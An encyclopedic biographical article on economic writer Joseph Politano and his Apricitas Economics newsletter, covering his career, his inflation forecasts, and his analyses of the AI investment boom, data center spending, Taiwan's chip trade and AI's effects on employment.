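# Joseph Politano, author of the Apricitas Economics newsletter

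## Education, government work and the growth of the newsletter

Joseph Politano is an American economic analyst and data journalist who writes Apricitas Economics, a newsletter on Substack. Most issues use charts of official statistics, usually American, to explain some part of the economy. He started the newsletter in 2021 in his spare time while working at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and made it his full-time job the following year. His writing on inflation brought him his first large audience. He has since written about housing, trade, industrial policy and the boom in spending on artificial intelligence. Other economic writers use his work largely because he goes through public data that they seldom have time to examine themselves.

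### Before the newsletter

Politano earned a bachelor's degree in economics and political science from the George Washington University, according to *Joseph Politano*, a speaker biography from the apartment industry trade group NMHC. He then joined the US Peace Corps and worked on economic development projects in Uganda until he had to return home because of COVID-19, he said in the Macro Musings podcast episode *Joey Politano on Recent Inflationary Trends and the Future Outlook for Monetary Policy*. He said he then had to find his way and ended up with a government job. He started writing a few months into that job, which would put his arrival at the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) around the beginning of 2021.

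The BLS publishes the monthly figures on American jobs and inflation, which Michigan Public's *Trump's controversial nominee drops bid to head vital data-gathering agency* (2025) counts among the government's most closely watched economic reports. Politano's job was only distantly related to those reports. Big Think's contributor profile *Joseph Politano*, which is out of date and still lists him at the agency, gives his title as financial management analyst, supporting the bureau's surveys on labor market information and on occupational health and safety. He was therefore not a BLS research economist, and his later articles on how the bureau builds its estimates are better read as the work of a very attentive user of the data than as an insider's account.

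He seems to have learned much of his economics from blogs. He was ten when the financial crisis hit and barely remembers it, but he does remember growing up in the mid-2010s, when the economy felt bad and nobody could explain to him why. He went back through a decade of newsletters and posts about the Great Recession. He names Scott Sumner as a main influence, an economist who wants central banks to steer total spending in the economy. On Twitter he joined a group of young enthusiasts who called themselves the "Monetarist Teens", though most were not teens and he did not consider himself strictly a monetarist.

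Politano did not go on to an academic career. During his second appearance on the Macro Musings podcast, in the episode *Joey Politano on Fed Policy, Inflation, and the Current State of the US Economy*, host David Beckworth read out a tweet in which Politano complained that anyone who does not know by age 14 that they want an economics PhD, and how to get one, is unlikely to get one. Politano blamed this for the discipline's lack of diversity and admitted that he was personally mad about it.

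### From side project to full-time job

The newsletter began in June 2021. Its mission statement included a disclaimer that the views were Politano's own and not those of the BLS or the US government. *Apricitas* is Latin for sunshine, and Politano chose it to represent optimism and seeking truth through evidence. He learned only later that the *c* is pronounced like a *k*.

Politano has given several broadly compatible reasons for starting the newsletter. In the mission statement, he wrote that he wanted to refine his beliefs about economics in ways a classroom did not allow. In a later podcast interview, We Mean Business' *Business journalists embrace Substack as a full-time platform*, he said he had meant the first articles to persuade employers to hire him as a research assistant, but this failed. Money's *Joey Politano* (2022) also cites boredom with his day job.

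Money also describes an early plan to publish two articles a week, but other evidence points to a slower start. In *How writer recommendations unlocked growth for Joseph Politano*, a profile on Substack's own site, Politano recalled a strict rule of publishing one post every Saturday at 9:30 in the morning. He added a second weekly post only when he began charging. Apricitas Economics' *Sitemap* for 2021 is consistent with his account, listing thirty-odd posts over roughly thirty weeks. They include "Keep Enhanced Unemployment - Forever" and "Fight Inflation - With Housing", a good deal on how statisticians measure inflation, and one piece on automation and employment.

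Nine people signed up for Apricitas on its first day. Five months later, on November 10, 2021, a post on inflation data spread widely and brought in 250 subscribers in four days, raising the total from about 500 to about 750. Growth was faster in 2022, and a large share of it came through other newsletters. Substack lets writers recommend one another to new subscribers, and Politano credited almost 80 publications with sending him more than 8,000 readers, at a time when he had a little over 18,000. Substack published those figures to promote the feature, so it had reason to pick a flattering case. But the figures came from Politano, and they suggest that his most valuable early readers were other writers. He thought so too, arguing that a one-person publication can go deep into a narrow subject and journalists can then repackage its findings for their own audiences.

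By mid-2022 he had more ideas than he had time to write about in the evenings. He left the BLS early in August and announced the change some weeks later in Apricitas Economics' *Taking the Leap*. By then he had published 78 articles and 438 charts and had more than 12,000 readers. He told We Mean Business that if you are going to have a business that fails, you should do it in your twenties. He opened paid subscriptions in September at $14.99 a month or $149.99 a year, arguing that news had become cheap but analysis had not. The Saturday posts stayed free, and paid subscribers got an additional in-depth article each week.

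Apricitas Economics grew after Politano began working on it full-time. Money reported 17,000 subscribers in December 2022. The newsletter's sign-up notice listed more than 21,000 in January 2023, and Politano gave a figure of 23,000 on Macro Musings that March. A post marking his first year of full-time work reported more than 20,000 new subscribers and a readership that had almost tripled. The NMHC biography lists more than 45,000 subscribers, and a We Mean Business interview almost three years after he went full-time gives more than 67,000.

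He or his newsletter supplied all of these counts, which include people who pay nothing. When Beckworth congratulated him on having over 20,000 paying readers, Politano corrected him on air. The only paid figure he has published, in the Substack profile, is 340 subscribers shortly after he began charging, or just under 2 percent of the list. At the full annual price, those subscriptions would have brought in about $51,000 a year, before the launch discount and Substack's cut. He had expected to live on savings for a long while, but a year later he wrote that the results had vastly exceeded his expectations.

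### Who noticed

Politano gained recognition before he made money from the newsletter. Politico and the *New York Times* had both mentioned him by the time of his first Macro Musings interview, which Beckworth recorded on March 21, 2022, and which was released on April 11 (Macro Musings, 2022). A copy of the show notes at Upcarta links to the Politico item, "Biden's Deep State is on Substack", a title that is presumably a joke about his day job.

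Paul Krugman's endorsement mattered most to Politano. Krugman, a Nobel laureate who was then a *New York Times* columnist, began to mention him by name in 2022, and according to Money, this helped convince Politano that going full-time was worth the risk. Beckworth said in 2023 that Krugman seemed to retweet or cite Politano every other day and had also named him in columns. Beckworth is hardly a neutral judge, since he plainly likes Politano and spent part of the interview presenting him as a disruptor of academic economics. But he also invited Politano back within a year, for an episode released on March 6 (Macro Musings, 2023), and spent most of both episodes asking technical questions about inflation.

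In 2024 Politano won a playful contest for the title of "Chief Neoliberal Shill", and the Center for New Liberalism, which ran the contest, interviewed him in its podcast episode *A New Chief Neoliberal Shill ft. Joey Politano*. The win reflects his popularity with one political crowd online more than the quality of his analysis. Big Think has published his pieces on monetary policy, migration within the United States after the pandemic, and AI and unemployment. Apricitas Economics recommends six other newsletters, including Matthew C. Klein's *The Overshoot* and Timothy B. Lee's *Understanding AI*.

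### Reading the boring surveys

In his second Macro Musings interview, Politano said he cannot compete with the *Wall Street Journal* on quantity, so he has to go deeper to give people a reason to pay for a one-man newsletter. Almost all of the data he uses is free, but breaking it down takes hours.

Politano's favorite example is a kind of survey that most rich countries have run for a couple of decades. It asks manufacturers why they are not running their plants at full capacity and offers a list of reasons, such as a shortage of materials, equipment or labor. For years the replies were uninformative because about nine in ten firms said they could not sell the extra output. During the pandemic, he said, the share of automakers blaming material shortages in one of these surveys rose from zero to 90 percent in two months. The series, which had been ignored for twenty years, became one of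 the best records of the chip shortage.

The other half of the method is comparing official series when they disagree. Politano (2023), in *A Special Preview of Critical Upcoming US Economic Data*, examined a large disagreement between two measures of employment. Each month the BLS asks businesses how many people are on their payrolls and asks households who has a job. Since March 2022 the payroll count had risen by nearly 3 million and the household count by less than 1 million. Part of the gap came from differences in definition. Someone with two jobs appears twice in the payroll count but once in the household count, and the payroll count leaves out farm workers and the self-employed. Adjusting for these differences narrowed the gap but did not close it.

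That left two possible sources of error. The household figures depend on an estimate of the total population, because the BLS scales them up from a sample. If the Census Bureau had underestimated immigration, for example, the employment figure would be too low, and the BLS would correct it in January without revising the earlier months, causing a jump in the series. The BLS also corrects the payroll figures each year against more comprehensive administrative records. An early estimate of that correction added almost 500,000 jobs for March 2022, but records for the end of the second quarter looked weaker than the survey. Politano declined to choose between the two explanations and told readers which releases over the next ten days might settle the question.

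Politano had also leaned toward the pessimistic view, worrying that the slowdown was worse than people appreciated. By March he was telling Beckworth that the new data had settled the question, showing that the labor market had grown substantially in 2022 and that his worry had been wrong. He had already written an article titled "The US Labor Market Was Stronger Than We Thought".

This way of working is slow, which is a disadvantage on a platform that rewards frequent posting. He told We Mean Business that his articles are half charts and half words, but the charts take 80 percent of the effort, and a single one can take five hours or more. He draws them in yellow on a dark background so that people will recognize them as his, as they recognize the *Financial Times* by its pink paper. He suspects that a fair number of subscribers click through the charts and never read the text. In the anniversary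 post, he calls his code "fixed capital" because a chart takes little work to update once he has built it. This helps him cover the same subjects month after month on his own.

### Inflation and the Federal Reserve

His writing on inflation is the best test of his judgment because his forecasts can now be compared with what happened. In a 2021 article headlined "Yes, Inflation is Transitory", he argued that the pandemic had shifted spending from services to goods, that factories could not keep up, and that both problems would fade as vaccination let people go out again and supply recovered.

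By March 2022 consumer prices had risen 7.9 percent in a year, and Politano said on Macro Musings that things would get worse before they got better. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised the price of oil, wheat and corn. He said those increases would reach consumers within a couple of months, followed by higher official rents. The BLS tracks what tenants pay in the same apartments over time, and most tenants signed their leases months ago, so a jump in the price of new leases takes most of a year to show up in the consumer price index. New leases had been climbing steeply, so he argued that official rents were bound to follow, whatever else happened. Asked whether inflation could reach double digits, he said it was possible but that he didn't know if he'd bet on it. Inflation peaked at 9.1 percent in June.

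A year later he used the same argument to explain why he expected official housing inflation to slow into early 2024. Private data showed new rents growing at close to normal rates, roughly 5 percent on one measure and 3.5 percent on another.

Some of his other forecasts were wrong. He said his big error was about supply chains. He had assumed that supply problems would pass fairly quickly, but he had been waiting three years for the car market to recover. He also erred on interest rates, predicting in 2022 that real rates (interest rates after inflation) would stay low in the long run because of aging populations, inequality and slow productivity growth. When Jason Furman, a former White House economist, suggested in 2021 that the Federal Reserve's rate might have to reach 5 percent within a year, Politano had disagreed. The Fed then raised its rate by 4.5 percentage points while employment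 kept growing, and Politano told Beckworth he had been embarrassingly wrong. He now thought the economy could bear much higher real rates than it had before the pandemic.

Politano has been more lenient than Beckworth about the Fed's responsibility for the inflation. His preferred gauge is gross labor income, the total that workers earn, because it moves slowly and is the steadiest part of overall spending. In early 2022 it had only just returned to its pre-pandemic trend, so he found it hard to say that the Fed should obviously have tightened in 2021, when unemployment was still high. He would take the pandemic response, inflation included, over the response to the 2008 crisis "every day and twice on Sunday". By 2023 he had moved somewhat closer to Beckworth's view. Total spending was then about $1.5 trillion above what forecasters had once expected, and he agreed that the United States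 had a good deal of excess demand. He still did not blame the inflation entirely on the Fed or on stimulus checks, since Britain, Australia and much of Europe had serious inflation with far less excess spending.

He had less patience with the claim, popular among some left-wing economists, that raising interest rates makes inflation worse. In one version, the government pays more interest to bondholders, who then spend it. He answered that these sums are small compared with other public spending and go mostly to rich people who save them. In another, banks earn wider margins and so lend more, but bank managers were reporting wider margins and less lending. He saw some merit in a third version, in which high rates restrict supply, because more expensive mortgages push would-be buyers into renting and raise rents for a while. But he thought that even in housing, the fall in demand eventually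 outweighed this effect.

Politano had been reading János Kornai, a Hungarian economist who studied why communist economies had constant shortages. Kornai's explanation was the "soft budget constraint", which means that a firm expects the state to cover its losses. Such a firm has no reason to stop buying, so it hoards materials and workers, and they become scarce. When factory surveys asked managers why they did not produce more, those in the Eastern Bloc said they lacked inputs, while Western managers said they lacked customers. In 2021 and 2022, Western managers increasingly cited a lack of inputs too.

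Politano reasoned that if only carmakers cannot find chips, the problem is isolated, but if everybody is short of inputs, there is too much money chasing them across the whole economy. The inference is not certain, because a pandemic that closes factories around the world would also cause shortages everywhere at once. He allowed for that, attributing part of the later improvement to new capacity and part to weaker demand. Still, the reasoning led him to think that monetary policy might have been partly driving problems he had previously attributed to supply and considered outside the Fed's control. In March 2023, he still put the chance of spending returning to normal without a recession at about 50%.

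## His analyses of the AI investment boom

Politano's first full article on AI appears to be *The AI Investment Boom*, published in Apricitas in October 2024, almost two years after the release of ChatGPT. The article uses Microsoft's recent agreement to pay for the reopening of a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which would power its data centers, to introduce the rise in US fixed investment, or spending on assets that last more than a year, such as buildings, computers and software.

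American data center construction was then running at an annualized rate of $28.6 billion, which the Census Bureau calculates by estimating one month's spending, adjusting it for the season, and scaling it to a full year. The rate had risen 57% in one year and 114% in two, and roughly equaled what the country spent on building restaurants, bars and shops. It covered only the buildings, so Politano used trade data to track the machines inside them. Net imports of computer parts reached a record in July 2024, and net imports of large computers did the same in August. Together, the two categories had totaled more than $65 billion in a year.

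He also examined who was buying. Software companies used to need little beyond offices and workstations, and Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it. In the first half of 2024 Facebook, by then called Meta, reported capital expenditure of $15.2 billion, which is spending on long-lived assets, including assets abroad. Software publishers' investment in equipment had risen 96% since 2021 after inflation. Their revenue had recovered from the "Techcession", his word for the slump in US tech revenue and hiring in 2022 and 2023, but their hiring had not.

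### The trillion-dollar total

Politano made a much bigger claim in *America's $1T AI Gamble* (Apricitas, 2026). The article probably dates from February. Its construction figure, up a little over 18% in a year, matches the data for October 2025, which were still the newest available when The Real Deal published *Data center spending surges as AI demand reshapes construction* (2026) on February 2.

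The trillion dollars is the sum of three annualized rates:

| Component | Annualized rate | Share of the sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center construction | $42 billion | 4% | Buildings only |
| Computers and related equipment | $270 billion | 25% | All business computers, for AI or not |
| Software | $750 billion | 71% | All software investment, for AI or not |

They add up to about $1.06 trillion, which Politano put at roughly 3.5% of GDP.

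Most of this is software, the figure least useful for measuring AI investment because it counts a hospital's new billing system just as it counts a language model. Politano wrote that a growing share goes to training, deploying and integrating AI systems, but he didn't estimate that share. Without software the total falls to $312 billion, or about 1% of GDP, and even that includes ordinary office computers and data centers unrelated to AI. He also gives the computer figure in real terms, while the Census Bureau reports construction in current dollars. Strictly, one can't add the two, but this can't matter very much because software makes up seven-tenths of the total.

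Another approach is to count only what businesses have added since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Computer investment had risen 77% since then, which implies an increase of about $117 billion from a starting point of about $153 billion. Construction adds roughly $28 billion, for a total of about $145 billion a year in extra physical investment, a little under 0.5% of GDP. This measure is also crude, because it counts all of the growth as AI investment and leaves out AI equipment that companies bought in place of older kinds of computers. Politano gave no growth rate for software, so its increase can't be calculated the same way.

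He thought the trillion was, if anything, too low, because official statistics have trouble accounting for computer parts and capturing all software development. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), by Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga of the Bank of Italy, warns that statisticians may misclassify AI servers as intermediate inputs (things a business uses up in production), which don't count as investment. Politano's own trade figures also suggest an undercount. Real imports of computers, parts and peripherals were running at nearly $400 billion a year, well above the $270 billion that the accounts recorded as business investment in computers. Some of the difference must be laptops that households bought and parts that went into machines for export, so it doesn't measure the size of any undercount.

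The trillion dollars is therefore a reasonable total for American technology investment but a poor one for AI investment. This matters most for his historical comparisons. Politano wrote that the AI boom, as a share of the economy, dwarfs the peak of the broadband, electricity and interstate highway buildouts and vastly exceeds the Manhattan and Apollo projects. That might well be true if AI made up the full 3.5% of GDP, but it is much less obvious if AI made up 1% or less.

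His evidence from company accounts is narrower and holds up better. He expected capital expenditure by the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centers, to exceed $600 billion in 2026, up from $370 billion in 2025. His figures cover Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. Amazon alone planned to spend $200 billion, and Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion. The forecast now looks cautious. KPMG's *Construction spending lags overall* (2026), published in July, reported that hyperscaler spending was on track for $725 billion. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reported forecasts that the five largest US technology firms would roughly double their 2025 total of $380 billion.

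These sums can't simply replace the trillion, because part of the money goes abroad. Microsoft, for example, promised only that more than half of its planned $80 billion for fiscal 2025 would be spent in the United States. But a jump of more than $230 billion in one year at four companies is hard to explain without AI. Politano also found no similar jump in other rich countries. Computer investment was still below its 2022 peak in Canada and Britain, and it was not accelerating rapidly in the European Union or Japan.

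### The construction figures and their revision

In the same article Politano wrote that data center construction had risen more than 300% since the launch of ChatGPT. This does not fit his other figures. A 300% rise to $42 billion would mean starting from about $10.5 billion, but the growth rates in the 2024 article imply about $13.4 billion in the summer of 2022. The Strategy Stack's *Data Center Boom* describes one of his 2025 charts, which showed spending above $40 billion in June of that year, an increase of 190%. Traders Union's *U.S. data center construction soars to record $51 billion a year* reports that in mid-2026 he put spending at nearly $51 billion, an increase of 268%. Both imply a base just under $14 billion.

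From that base, $42 billion is an increase of about 200%, or a tripling, and he probably wrote the multiple as if it were the increase. Our World in Data's *How much is the US spending on building data centers?* (2026) also shows that spending nearly tripled between late 2022 and January 2026, after adjusting for inflation.

On July 1, 2026, the Census Bureau revised its seasonally adjusted construction figures back to January 2019, as ACEC's *New Data Signals Shift from Manufacturing to Digital Infrastructure* (2026) explains. Politano's $42 billion was the original estimate for October 2025. Peck (2026), in *Data center boom stays red-hot*, put spending in October 2026 at $105.2 billion, up 93.9% from a year earlier. That implies about $54 billion for October 2025, so Politano's number was some $12 billion too low. He had warned readers that the official data undercounted AI investment,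 but he was worried about computer parts and software and took the construction figures at face value.

The revision also makes his later figures tricky to compare. His $51 billion matches the April 2026 estimate of $50.7 billion that Metal Construction News (2026) reported before the change. Part of the apparent doubling in six months, from that figure to October's $105.2 billion, comes from better counting. Within the revised series, the annualized rate rose by $49.7 billion, or about 90%, between the start of the year and October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Data-Center Construction Spending Reaches Record Annualized $105.2 Billion* (2026).

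Most of that came in the second half of the year. As late as May, KPMG reported that spending had risen only 23% in a year. By July the rate was above $75 billion, according to Axios (2026), and it then grew by at least 8% a month. The Census Bureau will probably revise the October figure again, and its *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026* (2026) cautions that establishing a trend in a single category of construction can take as long as eight months. Still, spending rose in October for the eleventh month in a row. In February Politano had written that data centers rivaled offices as a category of construction. By October the country was spending more than twice as much on data centers as on offices.

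### Electricity

The Census Bureau breaks down data center spending only by region, so in 2024 Politano used electricity sales to see which states were adding data centers. Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centers, in the suburbs of Washington, and its commercial power use had risen 30% since 2019, the largest increase of any state in absolute terms. Commercial use had risen 10% in Texas and more than 45% in North Dakota, where several data centers opened in 2022, though North Dakota started from a very small base. These figures are indirect evidence about AI, since commercial users include shops and offices, and Texas had also worked to attract cryptocurrency miners.

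Nationally, commercial power use had grown only 5% between 2007 and 2023, but the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, was forecasting 3% growth for 2024 alone. Politano pointed out that businesses were still adding less to demand than new factories or homes switching to electricity.

By early 2026 that had reversed. Commercial sales had grown significantly more since 2019 than residential or industrial sales, and the agency expected further growth of 2.6% in 2026 and 4.3% in 2027. The growth was concentrated in PJM, the grid that serves Virginia and much of the mid-Atlantic, and in the grid that covers most of Texas. Commercial electricity prices had risen nearly 7% in a year. Politano said data center demand contributed to the increase but did not estimate how much.

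### Why the boost to growth is small

Several prominent commentators said, more or less, that AI accounted for most of America's recent economic growth. Carpinelli and colleagues collected some of their statements. Jason Furman calculated that information processing equipment and software made up 92% of the increase in demand in the first half of 2025. Paul Krugman, whose endorsement had helped Politano go full-time, wrote that the AI boom was driving "most, possibly all" of recent growth.

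Politano disagreed because of imports. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians add up spending by people, businesses and government, add exports, and subtract imports, which other countries produced. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that deploying one modern rack of AI servers costs about $4.5 million, roughly two-thirds of it for the rack itself. If the buyer imports the rack, statisticians add about $3 million to GDP as investment and subtract the same amount as imports. Only the other $1.5 million or so, for things like the building, wiring and cooling, can add to American output.

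Politano subtracted imports from AI investment to estimate how much it added to growth in the economy as a whole. In the third quarter of 2025, GDP grew at an annualized rate of 4.4%, and AI investment net of imports contributed 0.3 percentage points of that. He concluded that the economy was buoyed by the AI boom but "nowhere near entirely driven by it".

In the same article, Politano credited the output of the computing infrastructure industry, which includes the companies that run data centers, with 0.57 points of that 4.4%. This figure is easy to confuse with the 0.3 points, which come from breaking down GDP by who bought the output and measure the building of AI capacity. The 0.57 points come from breaking down GDP by which industry produced the output. They measure what the industry earns by running data centers, much of it from buildings that already existed. Adding the two figures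 would be a mistake because each is part of a different breakdown of the same total.

The Bank of Italy estimates are close to his. Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted technology imports from all investment in information processing equipment and software, and found contributions of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points in the first three quarters of 2025. Without the subtraction, the first-quarter figure would have been above one point. Consumer spending contributed 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points over the same quarters, considerably more than technology investment in the second and third.

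Their industry-side estimates, like his, were higher, at 0.5 points in the first quarter and 0.7 in the second. But they combined three industries, which were computer manufacturing, computer systems design, and data processing and related services. The last of these, the closest to Politano's computing infrastructure, contributed only 0.14 points in the second quarter. His 0.57 for the third quarter may reflect an unusually strong three months rather than the normal pace.

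Subtracting imports can also understate AI's contribution to GDP. Nvidia designs its AI chips in the United States and has them made in Taiwan, so the price of an imported server includes a return on American design work. If statisticians do not record that income as a services export, it is missing from US GDP. Carpinelli and colleagues raise this as a possible source of error but do not estimate its size. They also expect sales of computing from finished data centers to add to GDP soon, on a scale comparable to the investment so far. Both points suggest that 0.3 points is toward the low end of AI's contribution, but they are not enough to support the claim that AI was behind nearly all of the growth in 2025.

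### Tariffs, Taiwan and chip controls

Politano found that the imports behind the AI boom had mostly escaped the Trump administration's tariffs. In November 2025 the United States imported nearly $42 billion of computers and parts tariff-free, by far the largest exemption in the trade war. That was more than 16% of all goods imports that month and about as much as the country bought from the entire Eurozone. It also equaled his figure for a full year of data center construction, which suggests how little of the money goes into the buildings.

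A tariff would have added to prices that were already rising. Electronics nearly always get cheaper over time, but in early 2026 computer prices were rising faster than at any time on record except the worst of the pandemic chip shortage. Memory prices had more than tripled in a year.

Most of the imports came from Taiwan, Mexico and Malaysia. Taiwan is home to TSMC, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and US imports from there had risen 670% in three years. Mexico assembles computers, and desktops had overtaken cars and pickup trucks as its largest export to the United States. Politano noted that the Mexican computers mostly contain Taiwanese chips, so the direct trade figures understate how much the United States depends on Taiwan.

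In March, Politano (2026) examined the boom's effect on Taiwan in *Taiwan's Modern Miracle*. Taiwan's GDP grew by about 5.4% in the last quarter of 2025, an annualized rate of 23.6%. Growth over the whole year was more than 12%, the fastest in nearly half a century, and most of it came from net exports. Direct US imports from Taiwan now exceeded those from China for the first time since 1992.

He argued that this trade also protects Taiwan, because China is much less likely to attack the island while it needs Taiwanese chips, and the United States is much more likely to defend it while it needs them too. This is why Taiwan's chip industry is known as its "silicon shield". Trade data can show how dependent the two countries are, but not whether that dependence would prevent a war. Politano largely assumed that it would.

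Both governments want to depend less on Taiwan, but they need its chips now. Politano described a similar conflict in American policy on chip exports to China. Washington wanted to hold back Chinese AI but also to keep Chinese companies reliant on American hardware. It barred sales of Nvidia's top chip, the B300, and of the B30A, a slightly weaker version that Nvidia had hoped would be approved. It allowed sales of the less powerful H200, provided that the US government received 25% of the revenue. China at first banned the H200, hoping to get better chips and to help its own manufacturers. By March, Politano reported, there were rumors that it would let ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent import up to 400,000 of them. In 2024 he had predicted that the United States would keep restricting China's access to the most advanced chips. He was right about the very best ones, but he had not foreseen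 that the government would allow sales of the next most powerful chips in exchange for a share of the revenue.

The American attempt to make more chips at home had some success. After the launch of ChatGPT, US semiconductor production rose 30% and the capacity of its plants rose 55%, helped by subsidies under the CHIPS Act of 2022. But imports from Taiwan grew so much faster that the US became more reliant on the island.

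Taiwan's position has its own weaknesses. Politano described a two-track economy in which chip workers prosper while everyone else makes little progress. The government has worked to keep the currency weak to help exporters, which makes imported food and energy more expensive, and the chip plants need more and more imported gas. Taiwan's statistics agency forecast growth of nearly 8% for 2026. With manufacturing now close to 40% of the economy, a reversal for the AI companies would hurt the island badly.

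## His views on AI, jobs and whether the spending will pay off

Politano has made firmer predictions about AI and jobs than about whether the companies paying for the boom will get their money back. His clearest is in a short Big Think video, *The surprising data on AI and unemployment rates*, in which he argued that AI would not raise unemployment and said he thought it had increased US employment. The video was online by December 2024, but he probably recorded it earlier that year, because he says ChatGPT came out "more than a year" ago.

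He pointed out that unemployment had stayed the same since ChatGPT's release and that employment was near a record high. The telephone, the internet and the smartphone had all created more jobs than they removed. Push-button elevators put operators out of work, and other jobs emerged. Most firms in a large Census Bureau survey said AI had not affected their staffing, and among the rest, more had added staff than cut it.

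He reasoned that people look for the most valuable work they can do, so when a machine takes over one kind of work, they move to another. He didn't claim to know what the new work would be. Five or ten years earlier, he said, people had worried most about self-driving vehicles replacing truck drivers, and now they worried about office workers. Millions of Americans already lose their jobs every year, and he thought the country should care about them whatever AI does later.

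### What the Census survey found

Politano didn't name the survey, but his description fits the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which included an added set of questions about AI from December 2023 to February 2024. According to *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024), the bureau contacted about 200,000 businesses every two weeks and about 16% replied, which left roughly 164,500 businesses to analyze. The bureau then weighted the replies to represent private employers outside farming.

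The bureau asked firms that used AI how it had affected their total employment over the past six months, and asked firms that expected to use it about the next six. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, in *The Impact of AI on the Workforce*, report these answers:

| Effect of AI on the firm's employment | Past six months | Next six months (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Increase | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| Decrease | 2.6% | 6.1% |
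| No change | 94.6% | 87.4% |

If this is the survey he meant, Politano described it accurately, but only about 52% of the firms that reported a change had added staff. The gap between the 2.8% that added staff and the 2.6% that cut staff is smaller than the survey's sampling error, so the survey doesn't support his claim that AI had increased employment.

The survey is better evidence that AI had not yet destroyed many jobs, though this evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests. In September 2023, 3.7% of firms used AI, rising to 5.4% in February 2024, and about three firms in every thousand had changed their staffing because of it, in either direction. The question also ignores the size of the change, so a firm that hired one person cancels out a firm that fired five hundred. It also misses firms that never adopted AI and lost business to competitors that did, as Bonney and colleagues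 acknowledge.

About 27% of the firms using AI had given it tasks that workers used to do, and nearly 85% of those had handed over only a small number. This fits Politano's view that work shifts as technology changes, but one would also expect it early on if larger job cuts were coming.

In a later round of the same survey, covering November 2025 to January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in some business function, and those firms employed 32% of workers, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). Part of the jump from 5.4% probably comes from the wording, since the earlier question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services". Cuts were still rare, at 2%. But Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) also found that deploying AI in business functions, and investing in operations to use it, correlated with falling employment. Firms that were already shrinking may have turned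 to AI to save money, so this doesn't show that AI caused the decline. Still, it is a worse sign for Politano's view than anything in the round he seems to have cited.

None of this can settle what more capable systems will do. His historical argument applies to them only if people always have something else to offer. Elevator buttons replaced one kind of work, and former operators could still do many other jobs that no machine could. In Thompson's podcast episode *The Case Against the AI Job Apocalypse*, the economist Alex Imas describes what he considers the best argument that AI is different, which he credits to Philip Trammell. AI could make existing goods cheaper and also invent endless new ones, such as immersive concerts with no human performers. People might then spend nearly all their money on things that machines make, and the share of income going to workers would shrink toward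 zero.

Imas doesn't expect this, because people often want a human involved. He points to Starbucks, which automated much of its service in the early 2020s and later decided it had gone too far and needed more baristas. Politano's answer is less specific. He says in the video that people will specialize in what humans do well, but he doesn't consider what happens if AI does nearly everything well.

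### Tech jobs and the Techcession

Politano's own data on the tech industry are much less encouraging than the video. In October 2024 he reported in Apricitas that tech companies had added only 32,000 jobs in a year, fewer than at any point in 2021, 2022 or the nine years before the pandemic. Software publishers and computing infrastructure companies, the two industries closest to AI, had added practically none. By early 2026, he wrote in the Apricitas article *America's $1T AI Gamble*, tech employment had fallen by roughly 20,000 jobs in a year.

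Steady total employment is consistent with this, because tech companies employ few people compared with the whole economy. About 5 million Americans leave or lose a job every month, and about as many start one, so a loss of 20,000 over a year barely changes the total. Politano made this point in 2023 in Apricitas' *What was the Tech-cession?*. Layoffs at Google and Amazon make national news because the companies are household names, but few people heard about the hiring at health care, hospitality and construction firms at the time, because most of those firms are not well known.

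The AI boom also creates jobs outside tech companies. In the 2024 article, he attributed part of a 30,000-job rise in commercial construction to data centers. Total pay in semiconductor manufacturing had risen 25% in a year, mainly because stock options at companies like Nvidia had become much more valuable.

In his 2023 article, he attributed the original slump to several causes, including higher interest rates, a fall in technology use after the early pandemic, and companies expanding faster than their business could support. He did not blame AI. He thought "slump" was almost too strong a word for the fall in employment. Layoffs in the information sector, which includes much of tech, reached 300,000 in the second half of 2022, but employment there fell by only 1%, and tech still had half a million more workers than before the pandemic.

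The downturn mainly hurt pay. Total compensation in tech grew at 15% to 20% in 2021 but was falling steeply by the end of 2022, because so much of it comes as stock and bonuses. In San Francisco and the two main Silicon Valley counties, total private-sector pay fell by 15% to 20%. This is a problem for the Big Think video, which measures the harm from AI by the unemployment rate, because Politano had already documented a downturn that would barely show up in unemployment figures.

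In 2024 he still attributed weak hiring to the "long shadow" of the Techcession. That explanation had become harder to defend, because revenue at the main types of tech company had grown 12% to 15% in a year. In 2026 he described a more lasting change, from companies that hired rapidly and owned little to companies that hire nobody and buy enormous amounts of equipment. He didn't say whether AI was doing the work that new employees would have done or whether the companies preferred to spend the money on computers.

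The job cuts can't have paid for much of the equipment. In 2021, average pay in the best-paid tech industry he listed was $314,000. Even at that rate, 20,000 jobs would cost about $6 billion a year, or 3% of the $215 billion increase in tech companies' physical assets. Companies may have saved more by not hiring, but these figures don't show how much.

Politano was gloomier in March 2026. According to IT Brew's *February tech jobs numbers paint a complicated picture* (2026), he said tech was again losing jobs at one of the fastest rates of the past twenty years, and put February's loss at around 12,000. The same article reports an analysis by the training company CompTIA in which tech occupations across the economy grew by 60,000 that month. Both can be true, because a programmer at a bank works in a tech occupation but not in the tech industry. In the quoted remarks, Politano discusses only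 the tech industry and doesn't mention AI as the cause, so he neither repeats nor withdraws his prediction about overall unemployment.

### The forecast of white-collar job losses

Some leaders of AI companies expect far worse. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs will disappear within five years, as Ezra Klein reports in *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen*. America First Policy Institute's *AI and the Labor Market* quotes a 2025 version of his forecast, in which unemployment reaches 10% to 20% within one to five years. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, expects AI to fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months.

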